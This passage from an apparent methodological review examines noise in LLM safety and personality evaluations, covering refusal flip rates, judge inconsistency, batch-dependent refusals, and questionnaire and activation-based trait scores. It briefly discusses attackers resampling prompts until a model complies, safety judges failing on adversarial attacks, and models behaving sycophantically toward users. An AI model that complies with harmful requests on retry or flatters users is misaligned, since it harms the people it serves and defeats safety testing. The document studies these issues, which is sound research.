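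To find out how many runs a safety test needs, Larsen drew smaller sets from the 20 runs of Llama 3.1 8B, this time labeled by a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. He checked how often a smaller set's majority label matched the full set's. He then repeated the check within each temperature, using its five runs as the full set.

| Runs drawn | All 20 runs | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
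| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – | – | – |
| 20 | 100% | – | – | – | – |

He recommends at least three runs per prompt for a benchmark and ten or more for decisions about deployment.

### Problems with the 20-run majority

Larsen calls the majority label of the full set the "ground truth", but the smaller sets he compares with it are drawn from that same set. As he points out, the 100% entries are true by construction. Ten runs drawn from 20 are also half of the runs that determine the label they are compared with. The reference label can also be wrong, and it is close to random when a model's true refusal rate on a prompt is near 50%. Even at a true rate of 60%, a new set of 20 runs has a 13% chance of containing more non-refusals than refusals and a 12% chance of a tie.

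The table suggests that pooling four temperatures explains only a small part of the disagreement between runs, although a change in temperature alone could flip a prompt's result. A single run disagrees with the pooled majority 7.5% of the time, and with the majority at its own temperature 5.8% of the time on average. Pooling therefore accounts for at most 1.7 of the 7.5 percentage points, and probably for less, since a majority of five runs fits its own runs more closely than a majority of 20 does.

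A flip rate is the share of prompts with mixed outcomes, so it grows with the number of runs per prompt. The range of 18 to 28% is therefore not comparable with a flip rate from a study that used five runs per prompt.

The larger problem is that a majority label is the wrong measure for many safety questions. If a model complies with a request in a fifth of its samples, the correct majority label is REFUSE, and three runs will produce that label 90% of the time. But about half of all three-run tests will contain no compliant response. The recommendation of three runs is therefore reasonable for finding out what a model usually does, but three are too few to reliably detect whether it sometimes helps with something dangerous.

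Larsen computed the expected number of attempts needed to get a compliant response for the 454 prompt-model pairs that had at least one, about 13% of all pairs across the four models. The median was two. He presents this as a danger "even for prompts that usually refuse". However, an expected two attempts means a compliance rate of about 50%, so in roughly half of these pairs the model complied at least as often as it refused. In those pairs, an attacker gains less from retrying than Larsen's wording suggests, because the first attempt would often have worked.

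The count of compliant responses also depends on the judge. Claude and Llama 70B both labeled 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and they agreed on 89.1%. Since most responses are plain refusals, two judges who labeled at random in the same proportions would agree on about 71%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, is (0.891 − 0.712)/(1 − 0.712), or 0.62. Of the 2,915 responses that Claude labeled COMPLY, Llama 70B labeled 940, almost a third, as REFUSE, the opposite end of the scale. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns against treating the difference as judge error, because the filter also removes truly ambiguous responses.

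### Failures as binomial events

A flip rate gives the share of prompts with mixed outcomes, but a company that expects a million requests would rather know how many responses will be unsafe. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows a model from reliability engineering for this. Each run of a prompt is an independent trial that fails with probability p, so the number of failures k in N runs follows a binomial distribution:

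P(k) = C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N runs fail. The estimate of p is k/N, and the expected number of failures in Q future requests is Q × p.

Broadwater took about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with five from each of 18 risk categories. He ran four models on them, sampling each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. He therefore took fewer samples as responses became more random, which is the opposite of what Larsen's table recommends. If a prompt has no failures in 100 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%. With 20 runs, the bound is about 14%.

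The assumption that runs are independent is least plausible at temperature 0, where repeated runs often produce the same text. In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses in all five greedy runs for 73% of prompts. A hundred copies of one response contain little more information than a single copy. Broadwater describes independence as a practical approximation and says that correlated runs would make the uncertainty estimates too low.

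Broadwater mainly compares GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with Google's smaller Gemma 3N E4B. In a conventional test with three greedy runs per prompt, they scored 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 greedy runs per prompt, 7.8% of GPT-OSS responses and 19.5% of Gemma responses counted as failures. He concludes that the conventional test concealed a large difference in reliability.

The number of runs can't explain this, however. Three runs per prompt give a noisier average than a hundred, but the expected value is the same. The conventional score gives half credit to responses that fail to refuse but aren't harmful. Applying that rule to the label rates from the 100 runs gives scores of about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, both at least four standard errors below the three-run scores. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps how the judge applied its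 rubric. The number of runs does help explain why a smaller share of prompts had no observed failures, since rare failures have more chances to appear in 100 runs.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. The rubric requires an explicit refusal of any harmful request, so a harmless answer that changes the subject fails. Gemma gave such answers in 14% of its responses. If only harmful content counts, Gemma fails 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS. Adding harmless answers that lack a refusal raises the ratio to 11.4, and adding incoherent text, which GPT-OSS produced in 6% of its responses, lowers it to 2.5.

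Temperature had little effect on the average failure rate for three of the models, but the rate for GPT-OSS fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8. These averages are compatible with Larsen's finding that higher temperatures make refusals less stable, because a model can become less consistent on individual prompts without failing more often overall. Checking whether this happened requires the failure rate for each prompt.

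### Verdicts that change on identical text

GPT-4o-mini judged each of Broadwater's responses only once, so his failure rates include any noise in its verdicts. This noise is easy to detect by judging the same response twice, because the two verdicts should match.

In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) ran this check on aisev, a tool that Japan's AI Safety Institute released publicly in September 2025 to put its AI safety evaluation guides into practice (Japan AISI, 2026). Tamba found that the code calls its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider's default of 1 applies. Over 20 identical runs, the pass/fail verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about 50% of the time. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict, even when the judge could choose only the single most probable token. Because these items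 were all borderline, the figures don't indicate how often the judge changes its verdict on ordinary responses.

Larsen's data give a better idea of how often a judge labels identical responses differently when classifying refusals. He ran the models at temperature 0, where the seed has no effect, so his five "seeds" are five reruns. Qwen 2.5 gave five byte-identical responses on 154 prompts. The judge, Claude, ran at its default temperature of 1 and gave mixed labels to the identical responses on nine of those prompts (5.8%). With Llama 3.1 8B's responses, it did so on one prompt out of 643.

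Qwen 2.5 had 81 flips at temperature 0, and Larsen notes that at least nine of them came from the judge, not the model. If the judge were equally noisy on the other 722 prompts, it would produce about 51 flips by itself. With only nine cases, the 95% interval runs from 27 to 94, so judge noise could explain anything from a third of the flips to all of them. This estimate is rough because it is based on prompts that always get the same response, which may be easier or harder to judge than the rest. Even so, it makes Qwen's flip rate at temperature 0 nearly useless as a measure of the model's own behavior.

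Judges that compare two responses can be noisy too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models each chose the better of two responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the task. Yagubyan calls this the flip rate, and it corresponds to one minus Larsen's index. The median was only 4 to 6%, because the verdicts rarely changed on most tasks but changed often on a few. These rates are close to a worst case, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and shuffled the order of the responses between trials. Shuffling would change the verdict of a judge that favors whichever response comes first, even without sampling noise.

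*Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of safety judges, also found that votes changed between runs at temperature 0. It attributes the changes to tiny computational differences that matter only when the judge rates both responses almost equally. If so, a split verdict indicates that the two responses were close, and a researcher who keeps only one verdict loses that information.

Variation between runs is often tolerable when scores are graded. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which a judge scored 30 fixed responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the correlation between the judge's mean scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. A judge this noisy can still rank responses well if its scores are averaged,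 but applying a yes/no threshold to single scores would flip many verdicts even though the responses hadn't changed.

### Refusals that change with the batch

The remaining source of noise is the computer that runs the model. Its rounding errors depend on how many requests it processes together, as Yuan and colleagues found for mathematics problems. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a workshop paper for the machine learning conference ICML, examines whether these differences in rounding can turn a refusal into compliance.

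The paired test runs the same prompt through the same model with greedy decoding, alone and in batches of up to 32, and a scorer compares the labels. Ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions serve as a control. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the labels changed on 0.51% of safety items and 0.14% of control items. Kadadekar examined 63 apparent flips by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scorer had misread. This correction lowers the estimated rate to about 0.16%.

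The correction relies on one reviewer, who checked only the apparent flips and so couldn't find real flips that the scorer missed. An extension to 15 models found flip rates between 0% and 2.39%, but it used automatic pattern matching without a similar review. If three quarters of those flips were also false, the true rates would be much lower.

In the extension, models whose text changed more often also had more refusal flips, with a correlation of 0.909. Kadadekar therefore recommends treating text changes as a warning sign. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a label can't change unless the text does. Scoring errors would strengthen it further, since each reworded refusal gives the scorer another chance to mislabel it.

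A smaller experiment provides the best evidence that batching causes the changes. Kadadekar used vLLM, a common program for serving models, to rerun 55 items whose labels had changed before. With the standard settings, 22 labels changed again, but no labels or text changed with a setting that makes the calculations independent of batch size. The other 33 labels did not change again even with the standard settings, which shows why apparent flips need to be rechecked.

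A rate of 0.16% is far below the 7.8% that Larsen found at temperature 0, where only the serving system and the judge can cause flips. The two studies differ in their models, prompts and labels, and Larsen compared five runs instead of two. Judge noise probably also explains part of the gap, at least for Qwen 2.5.

### Measuring the noise and subtracting it

Judge noise can be measured by having the judge label each response several times, in fresh sessions, and calculating how often two verdicts disagree. Verdicts on the same response can disagree only because of the judge, but verdicts on different responses to the same prompt can also disagree because the responses differ. Subtracting the first disagreement rate from the second leaves the part due to the responses. For yes/no labels, this difference is twice the variance between responses. The method is the same as separating within-prompt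 from between-prompt variance, but applied to verdicts within each response and responses within each prompt.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers the same harmful request ten times, and a judge labels each response five times. Seven responses get five "refusal" labels, one gets three, one gets two and one gets none.

| Pairs of verdicts | Share that disagree |
|---|---|
| On different responses | 34% |
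| On the same response | 12% |
| Difference, due to the responses | 22% |

The judge accounts for about a third of the disagreement here. A researcher who collected only one verdict per response would have attributed all of it to the model. She can re-judge just a random subset of responses to correct an average over many prompts, but for a claim about one prompt she needs repeated verdicts on that prompt's own responses, because judge noise is concentrated on borderline text.

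Comparisons between two conditions need a slightly different correction. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether judges change their verdict when the safety policy is reworded without changing its meaning. They ran the identical prompt three times at temperature 0, called the rate of disagreement "jitter", and subtracted it from the rate at which rewording changed the verdict. This left an excess of up to 9.1% of verdicts for the small judges they tested and no excess for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model.

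This subtraction gives zero when the rewording has no effect, as it should, but it can understate a real effect. Suppose a judge calls a response unsafe 60% of the time under the original policy and 90% of the time under the new wording. Verdicts under the two wordings disagree 42% of the time, and reruns of the original disagree 48% of the time, so the corrected effect is −6 percentage points. The new wording made the judge steadier, which hides the change. Rerunning both versions fixes this. If p and q are the two rates, then

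disagreement between versions − average disagreement within versions = (p − q)²

In the example, this is 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09, or 0.3². The same formula could separate the effect of temperature from sampling noise in Larsen's data by comparing pairs of runs at different temperatures with pairs at the same temperature.

The simplest test for serving noise is to run each prompt several times with greedy decoding and compare the texts before a judge labels them. If the texts are identical, the serving system caused no flips. If they differ, the researcher can have them labeled, correct for judge noise, and attribute the remaining flips to the serving system. If she runs the model on her own hardware, she can also turn on batch-independent calculations and check that the differences disappear.

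Subtracting the greedy flip rate from a flip rate at temperature 1 would be a mistake, though. Suppose two opening tokens have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and rounding moves each by 0.3 percentage points. Under greedy decoding, this can reverse the choice and change the whole response. At temperature 1, it lowers the chance of the first token from 50.1% to 49.8%, a change too small to detect with any practical number of samples. Rounding adds almost nothing to the variation that random sampling already produces. A systematic shift in the refusal rate between batch settings could matter at temperature 1, and finding one requires estimating the rate under each setting. Kadadekar's advice to test refusals at the batch setting that users will get applies here too, although he tested only greedy decoding.

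None of these corrections removes the systematic judge errors described earlier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared safety judges with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that the judges' accuracy often fell to near chance on responses to adversarial attacks, which tend to distort a model's writing. A researcher who reports that a model refuses inconsistently should therefore read a sample of the apparent flips and some of the prompts where the label never changed.

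## Personality scores across repeats, prompts and conversations

Psychologists had to deal with inconsistent behavior in people long before language models existed. A person who talks to everyone at one party may sit silently through the next, so one evening is weak evidence of how outgoing they are. Researchers now give personality questionnaires to language models, and some repeat them dozens of times. The scores often barely change between runs, but they can still be wrong and may not match the model's behavior.

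### Averages and distributions in people

In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that averages over many occasions are far more predictable than single acts. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, explains that day-to-day deviations, such as being a little more or less assertive than usual, tend to cancel out. Suppose behavior on one day correlates at 0.2 with behavior on another. If the deviations are independent, the variance formulas given earlier imply a correlation of 0.71 between two ten-day averages and 0.83 between two 20-day averages.

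One objection is that people's averages may be stable only because they keep meeting the same situations. This objection is even stronger for language models. If a researcher runs the same 20 prompts on Monday and Friday, the situations are identical, and the two averages will agree whenever she draws enough samples. She needs new prompts to find out whether the trait extends beyond those 20.

In three studies, Fleeson (2001), in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions*, had people repeatedly report their current behavior over two to three weeks of everyday life. The reports covered the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait, yet the differences between people's averages were almost perfectly stable. People also differed stably in how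 much they varied. Fleeson therefore described a trait as a distribution of momentary states. On this view, someone who is mildly sociable all day differs from someone who alternates between silence and exuberance, even if their averages match.

*Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) later added an explanatory part to this descriptive one, to account for why people react differently to situations. The two parts resemble the behavioral and internal readings of commitment.

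Fleeson's within-person variability includes both a person's reactions to different situations and the variation that would remain if the same situation repeated exactly. A researcher can separate the two in a language model by rerunning the same prompt.

### Twelve thousand lists of uses for a bottle

Haase and colleagues did this in their study of uses for a plastic bottle. They collected the 12,000 responses in December 2025, using each provider's default settings. One of the ten prompts was a plain request. Five followed known prompting strategies, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet, and four made minor changes, such as adding typos. An automated scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and a response's originality was the average of its ideas' ratings.

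In the earlier results, repeats accounted for about a tenth of the variance in originality, the choice of model for 40.94%, combinations of model and prompt for 12.07%, and the prompt for the rest. For the number of ideas, repeats accounted for about a third of the variance, the choice of model for 51.25%, combinations of model and prompt for 10.83%, and the prompt for the rest.

These shares allow a rough estimate of how often a comparison based on single responses gets the order wrong. If the true differences and the sampling noise both follow normal distributions, the probability of a wrong order is

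arctan(σₙ / σₜ) / π

where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise and σₜ that of the true differences. A coin flip would be wrong 50% of the time.

| Which scores higher? | Originality, one response each | Originality, ten each | Number of ideas, one response each | Number of ideas, ten each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompts, same model | 14% | 5% | 31% | 14% |
| Two models, same prompt | 13% | 4% | 20% | 7% |

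A researcher who tries two prompts once each and keeps the one that produced more ideas would therefore choose the wrong prompt almost a third of the time.

Originality looks steadier partly because each score combines many ideas. The average response contained about 48, so most of the canceling that Epstein described had already happened within each response. The originality of a single idea would vary much more. The prompt's share of the variance also depends on which prompts the study included. The four minor changes scored about the same as the plain request, so a study of minor changes alone would have attributed a smaller share to prompts and a larger share to repeats. Haase and colleagues add that their repeats may include changes in server load or model version, and that they tested only one task.

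Repeating a prompt is also no substitute for varying it. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the 12 models when told it was a creative genius and as low as 11th on other prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro always ranked first or second. Each rank came from an average over about 100 samples, so the prompt changed Grok's position, and more samples of one prompt would not have revealed this. The study nevertheless presents Grok's changing rank as a danger of relying on a single sample.

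### Personas that hold in self-reports and fade in conversation

A persona is a character that the prompt tells a model to play. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and included a control condition without a persona. Each model described a typical workday and then filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36. Three language models that had not seen the persona rated the description on the observer version of the same scale. The study used three versions of each persona prompt and about 50 runs per condition, with 3,473 conversations in total.

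Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that the assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% of the variance in observer ratings. The model and the prompt version explained little, and 6.8% of the variance in self-reports and 7.2% in observer ratings remained unexplained. They attribute this remainder to differences between repeated runs of the same setup and conclude that the personas are highly stable.

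The remainder is an unreliable guide to stability, for two reasons. First, the personas were chosen to lie far apart, with average self-reports of 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0, and such large differences make all other variation look small. Second, the statistical model has no terms for combinations of persona, model and prompt, so their effects end up in the remainder. The prompt version had a large effect on the moderate persona, whose average self-reports ranged from 15.1 with one version to 21.1 with another. This implies that prompt version accounted for about 40% of the variance in that persona's self-reports, compared with 0.5% in the study as a whole. Identical runs probably varied less than the remainder suggests. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-reports for the moderate persona had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

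In a second experiment, the models talked with a neutral partner about their day for 18 turns and were tested after turns 6, 12 and 18. Self-reports changed by no more than 0.2 points on average for the three personas. Observer ratings of the high-symptom persona fell from 17.5 to 14.0, and those of the moderate persona from 13.2 to 10.8.

The self-reports may have held steady because the models still had the persona description when they filled in the questionnaire. The observers saw only the conversation. Their falling scores could mean that the models expressed the persona less, but Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that the conversation may also have drifted to other topics or the observers may have judged longer texts differently. Agreement between the three observers also dropped, from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. Five psychologists had confirmed that the language models'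 ratings were close to human ones, but they read 20 workday descriptions from the first experiment, not long conversations.

### Simulated patients with consistent but wrong scores

*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) used five published case histories of patients whose scores on a standard eating disorder questionnaire were known, whereas the ADHD personas had no correct score. Six models played each patient up to 50 times per condition and filled in the questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 6, without seeing the patient's published score.

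For five of the six models, the standard deviation across runs was only 2 to 4% of the mean. The answer was the same in every run for 30% of the combinations of question and condition. But most of the averages were too high, especially for the milder cases.

| Patient's diagnosis | Published score | Averages of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Bulimia nervosa | 5.25 | 4.91 to 5.68 |
| Anorexia nervosa with bingeing and purging | 4.30 | 4.86 to 5.97 |
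| Binge eating and night eating | 3.60 | 4.52 to 5.76 |
| Binge eating disorder | 3.49 | 3.98 to 5.39 |
| Purging disorder | 2.64 | 4.08 to 5.37 |

The expected squared error of a single run is the squared bias plus the variance. For the patient with purging disorder, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average was 5.12, which is 2.48 too high and gives a squared bias of 6.15. With a standard deviation of about 0.2, typical for this study, the variance is 0.04. Bias therefore makes up more than 99% of the squared error, so averaging more runs would barely reduce it.

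The bias came mainly from questions about body shape and weight, which the models answered near the top of the scale for every patient. Answers at the top of a scale have little room to vary, so the same stereotype could produce both the error and the consistency. Four models scored between 0 and 0.27 when they played a healthy person, so they could give low scores when prompted to.

The error also went undetected when three language models scored the patients from their accounts alone. The models' average score was 5.15, close to the average self-report of 5.20. A rater who relies on an exaggerated account will also exaggerate the illness. The published scores are also imperfect, because each comes from a single test and people's scores change somewhat on retesting, but Haase and colleagues consider this variation far too small to explain the gaps.

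The patient study left 35% of the variance unexplained, about five times the share in the ADHD study, even though the patients' scores hardly changed between runs. Like the ICC, this share depends on how much the cases differ, and the simulated patients had similar average scores.

### The same questions in a different order

The persona studies kept the questionnaire fixed and resampled the answers. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues instead varied the order of the questions, and in most experiments they turned off random sampling by setting the temperature to 0. They gave 25 open models the Big Five questionnaire and a test of manipulative, narcissistic and callous traits, each in 250 random question orders. They asked the questions one at a time and kept the earlier answers in the conversation.

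Even the models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on 5-point questions. For the four largest models, the spread increased when the questions were also reworded. These results are compatible with the steady persona scores because they measure variance between prompts rather than within one. A model can answer a fixed questionnaire the same way every time but answer a question differently when the questions before it change.

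Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior, which is a strong conclusion to draw from these numbers. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 once has a standard deviation of 0.3. That figure is also for a single question, while the Big Five questionnaire has 44 questions for five traits, or about nine per trait. If the deviations were independent, averaging nine questions would reduce a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.1. The reduction would be smaller if the deviations shared a cause, such as an early answer that affects all the later ones. Tosato and colleagues also point out that larger models give more extreme answers, so these models may vary less partly because answers near the ends of the scale have less room to vary.

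In most comparisons, answers varied more when models reasoned before answering, yet many models became more certain of their answers, as measured by the probability of the answer tokens. This combination, which Tosato and colleagues call a paradox, would be expected if the reasoning settles the answer, because different runs produce different reasoning and each run's reasoning leaves only one answer that fits. These tests used a temperature of 0.6 and random question orders, so the published spread mixes sampling noise with the effect of order. Running each order several times would separate them.

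### When self-reports predict behavior

Even a score that stayed the same across samples, orders and wordings would describe only what a model reports about itself. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared self-reports with behavior in 12 models. The models answered the Big Five questionnaire and another on self-control, then did tasks adapted from psychology. One task measured sycophancy by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. Others tested risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped word associations, and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

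Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable clearly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy.

The self-reports may still be useful despite the 52% figure, because a link that runs opposite to the human one can still predict behavior. But Han and colleagues found that the direction of the links differed between models and tasks, so a researcher would have to measure each link before relying on it.

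In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, published in June 2026, much of the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues) responds to its own earlier result by arguing that the Big Five were a poor choice of test. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.2 with specific behaviors, whereas stated intentions to do a particular thing correlate at about 0.47. The researchers therefore asked 11 models about the exact behavior in each task, for instance whether they intended to play the card game cautiously. They varied the temperature, seed and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and calculated correlations within each model.

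When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behavior about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 across three of the four tasks. Big Five scores did not predict behavior. Only 3 of 88 correlations were significant, and about four would be expected by chance. The team then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, and measured separately how well self-reports and behavior matched between the two set-ups.

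| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Self-reports across set-ups | Behavior across set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link disappeared when the questionnaire was no longer in the context. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that asking a model about a policy, such as going along with others, makes it more likely to adopt that policy in the next task. The average correlation for sycophantic behavior was −0.02, but two individual models give stronger evidence of priming, with correlations of −0.96 in Qwen 235B and −0.90 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random noise alone would give values near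 zero, so the questionnaire had probably changed the behavior systematically.

Stereotyped associations were almost perfectly repeatable, but models that reported stronger intentions to avoid bias in a given condition tended to show more bias in that condition. Self-reports can therefore predict this behavior, but in the opposite direction from what the models report. When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behavior across separate conversations. Giving the models personas made self-reports steadier in 75% of cases but did not restore the link to behavior in any model.

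### How much a steady questionnaire score is worth

Noise in either measure limits the correlation between them. The maximum is √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each measure with a repeat of itself. If the last two columns of the table serve as rough stand-ins for these, the maximum for honesty is √(0.81 × 0.45), or 0.60. The observed 0.53 is not far below it, so better questions could hardly improve the prediction, while averaging the behavior over more runs could. For the card game, the maximum is 0.31 and the observed value 0.12. (The stand-ins are imperfect because the two set-ups differed by more than chance, and the figures are averages over models.)

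Low within-prompt variance on a questionnaire raises this maximum. One or two runs then give almost the same score as fifty, and if the score fails to predict behavior, sampling noise in the questionnaire is not the reason. Low variance does not make the score predict behavior, however, and it leaves little variation from which to calculate a correlation. A researcher therefore has to compare different models or system prompts to find out whether the score predicts anything.

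Suppose a model gives the top rating to "I tell people when their work has flaws" in all 50 runs, yet praises a flawed business plan in five of ten responses. Its questionnaire answer is stable across runs, while its response to the plan varies. A researcher testing for sycophancy should therefore run the questionnaire only a few times and use most runs for varied tasks, each in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the questionnaire. Personality scores read from activations also need to be compared with behavior.

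## Personality scores read from activations

Questionnaire scores can shift when a researcher reorders or rewords the questions, even though the model hasn't changed. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, try to avoid this by reading personality from a model's activations. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), gives scores that barely change between sets of prompts. But it averages over many responses and limits the range of each score, so a model whose behavior varies between responses could still get a stable score.

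### From activations to a score out of 100

PVNI scores one Big Five trait at a time. For extraversion, it works as follows.

1. GPT-5.2 writes a set of open questions, such as how the model would spend a free evening, and two opposite instructions, one to be outgoing and one to be withdrawn. A third instruction is neutral.
2. The model answers every question under each instruction. Ma and colleagues average the activations over the tokens of each response and then over the questions. This gives one mean activation per instruction: h₊ (outgoing), h₋ (withdrawn) and h₀ (neutral).
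3. GPT-4.1-mini rates the outgoing and withdrawn responses from 0 to 100. The two average ratings, s₊ and s₋, serve as anchors. The judge never rates the neutral responses.
4. Subtracting h₋ from the other two means gives the trait direction, v = h₊ − h₋, and the neutral difference, n = h₀ − h₋.
5. The weight c = (n · v) / (v · v) measures how far along the trait direction the neutral responses lie, from 0 at the withdrawn mean to 1 at the outgoing mean. A negative weight becomes 0, and a weight above 1 becomes 1.
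6. The score is s₋ + c(s₊ − s₋).

The invented altruism example from earlier had means of (6, 5) and (2, 2), so v is (4, 3) and v · v is 25. If the neutral responses average (3, 4), then n is (1, 2) and c is (4 + 6)/25, or 0.4. With anchors of 10 and 90, the model's altruism score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

### Spread across ten sets of prompts

Ma and colleagues tested three small open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B). They compared PVNI with two Big Five questionnaires, of 50 and 120 items, and with open-ended elicitation, in which a judge rates the model's free answers. They ran each method on ten sets of questions and, separately, on ten versions of the role-play instructions. The questionnaire sets differed only in wording, while the sets for PVNI and open-ended elicitation contained different questions about the same trait.

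The table gives the standard deviation of the scores across the ten sets of questions, on a scale of 0 to 100. Each range covers the five traits.

| Model | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Open-ended elicitation | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.9 to 18.1 | 3.7 to 12.8 | 0.7 to 15.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.1 to 10.4 | 2.2 to 8.9 | 0.5 to 4.4 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.1 to 11.2 | 2.8 to 14.9 | 3.5 to 24.9 | 0.2 to 5.9 |

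PVNI had the smallest spread for every trait in every model, also when the role-play instructions changed. The margin varied a lot. For Qwen's extraversion, the standard deviation was 2.5 with PVNI and 15.3 with open-ended elicitation, but for Qwen's agreeableness the standard deviations were 0.68 and 0.69.

These figures measure variation between sets of prompts. They are little use for judging how much samples for one prompt vary, because each score already averages over the questions and over several runs. Ma and colleagues also remove most of the judge's randomness by averaging all the numbers from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, rather than using the single number it happens to produce.

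### How the anchors limit the score

A PVNI score can't fall outside its two anchors. Ma and colleagues publish the anchors for Qwen in a comparison of English and Chinese instructions. The last column below shows the standard deviation of the English score divided by the gap between its anchors.

| Trait (Qwen, English) | Lower anchor | Upper anchor | Midpoint | PVNI score | Spread as share of gap |
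|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 69.5 | 98.0 | 83.75 | 83.35 ± 1.06 | 3.7% |
| Conscientiousness | 74.0 | 99.0 | 86.50 | 87.55 ± 0.58 | 2.3% |
| Extraversion | 15.0 | 75.5 | 45.25 | 42.90 ± 2.75 | 4.5% |
| Agreeableness | 80.5 | 98.5 | 89.50 | 93.40 ± 0.79 | 4.4% |
| Neuroticism | 14.0 | 64.5 | 39.25 | 36.60 ± 0.88 | 1.7% |

Even when instructions told Qwen to be disagreeable, the judge gave its responses an average of 80.5 for agreeableness. Either Qwen largely ignored the instruction or the judge was generous. Either way, the agreeableness score must fall between 80.5 and 98.5, whatever Qwen does under the neutral instruction. With these anchors, if the weight c were a random number between 0 and 1, the score would have a standard deviation of 5.2, which is less than the 50-item questionnaire's 5.9.

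The real weights were much steadier than random ones, but the anchors distort comparisons between traits. Ma and colleagues observe that traits with low averages, such as extraversion and neuroticism, tend to have larger spreads, and suggest that scores are more uncertain when a trait is weak. As a share of the gap between anchors, however, extraversion and agreeableness have almost the same spread in Qwen, and neuroticism has the smallest of the five traits. Qwen's extraversion score moves more than its agreeableness score mainly because the extraversion anchors are further apart.

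More seriously, the midpoint column shows that the point halfway between the anchors, calculated without any neutral responses, is within four points of every PVNI score. Ma and colleagues argue that PVNI is valid as well as stable, because its five trait scores for Qwen have a correlation of 0.948 with those from open-ended elicitation, but the midpoints alone have a correlation of 0.947. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the judge's ratings of the two extremes, and this test gives almost no evidence about the neutral activations.

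The correlation would be weak evidence anyway, since it is calculated from only five traits and has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to nearly 1. A correlation also doesn't measure differences in level. Llama 3's profiles had a correlation of 0.990, but its neuroticism score was 12 with open-ended elicitation and 32 with PVNI.

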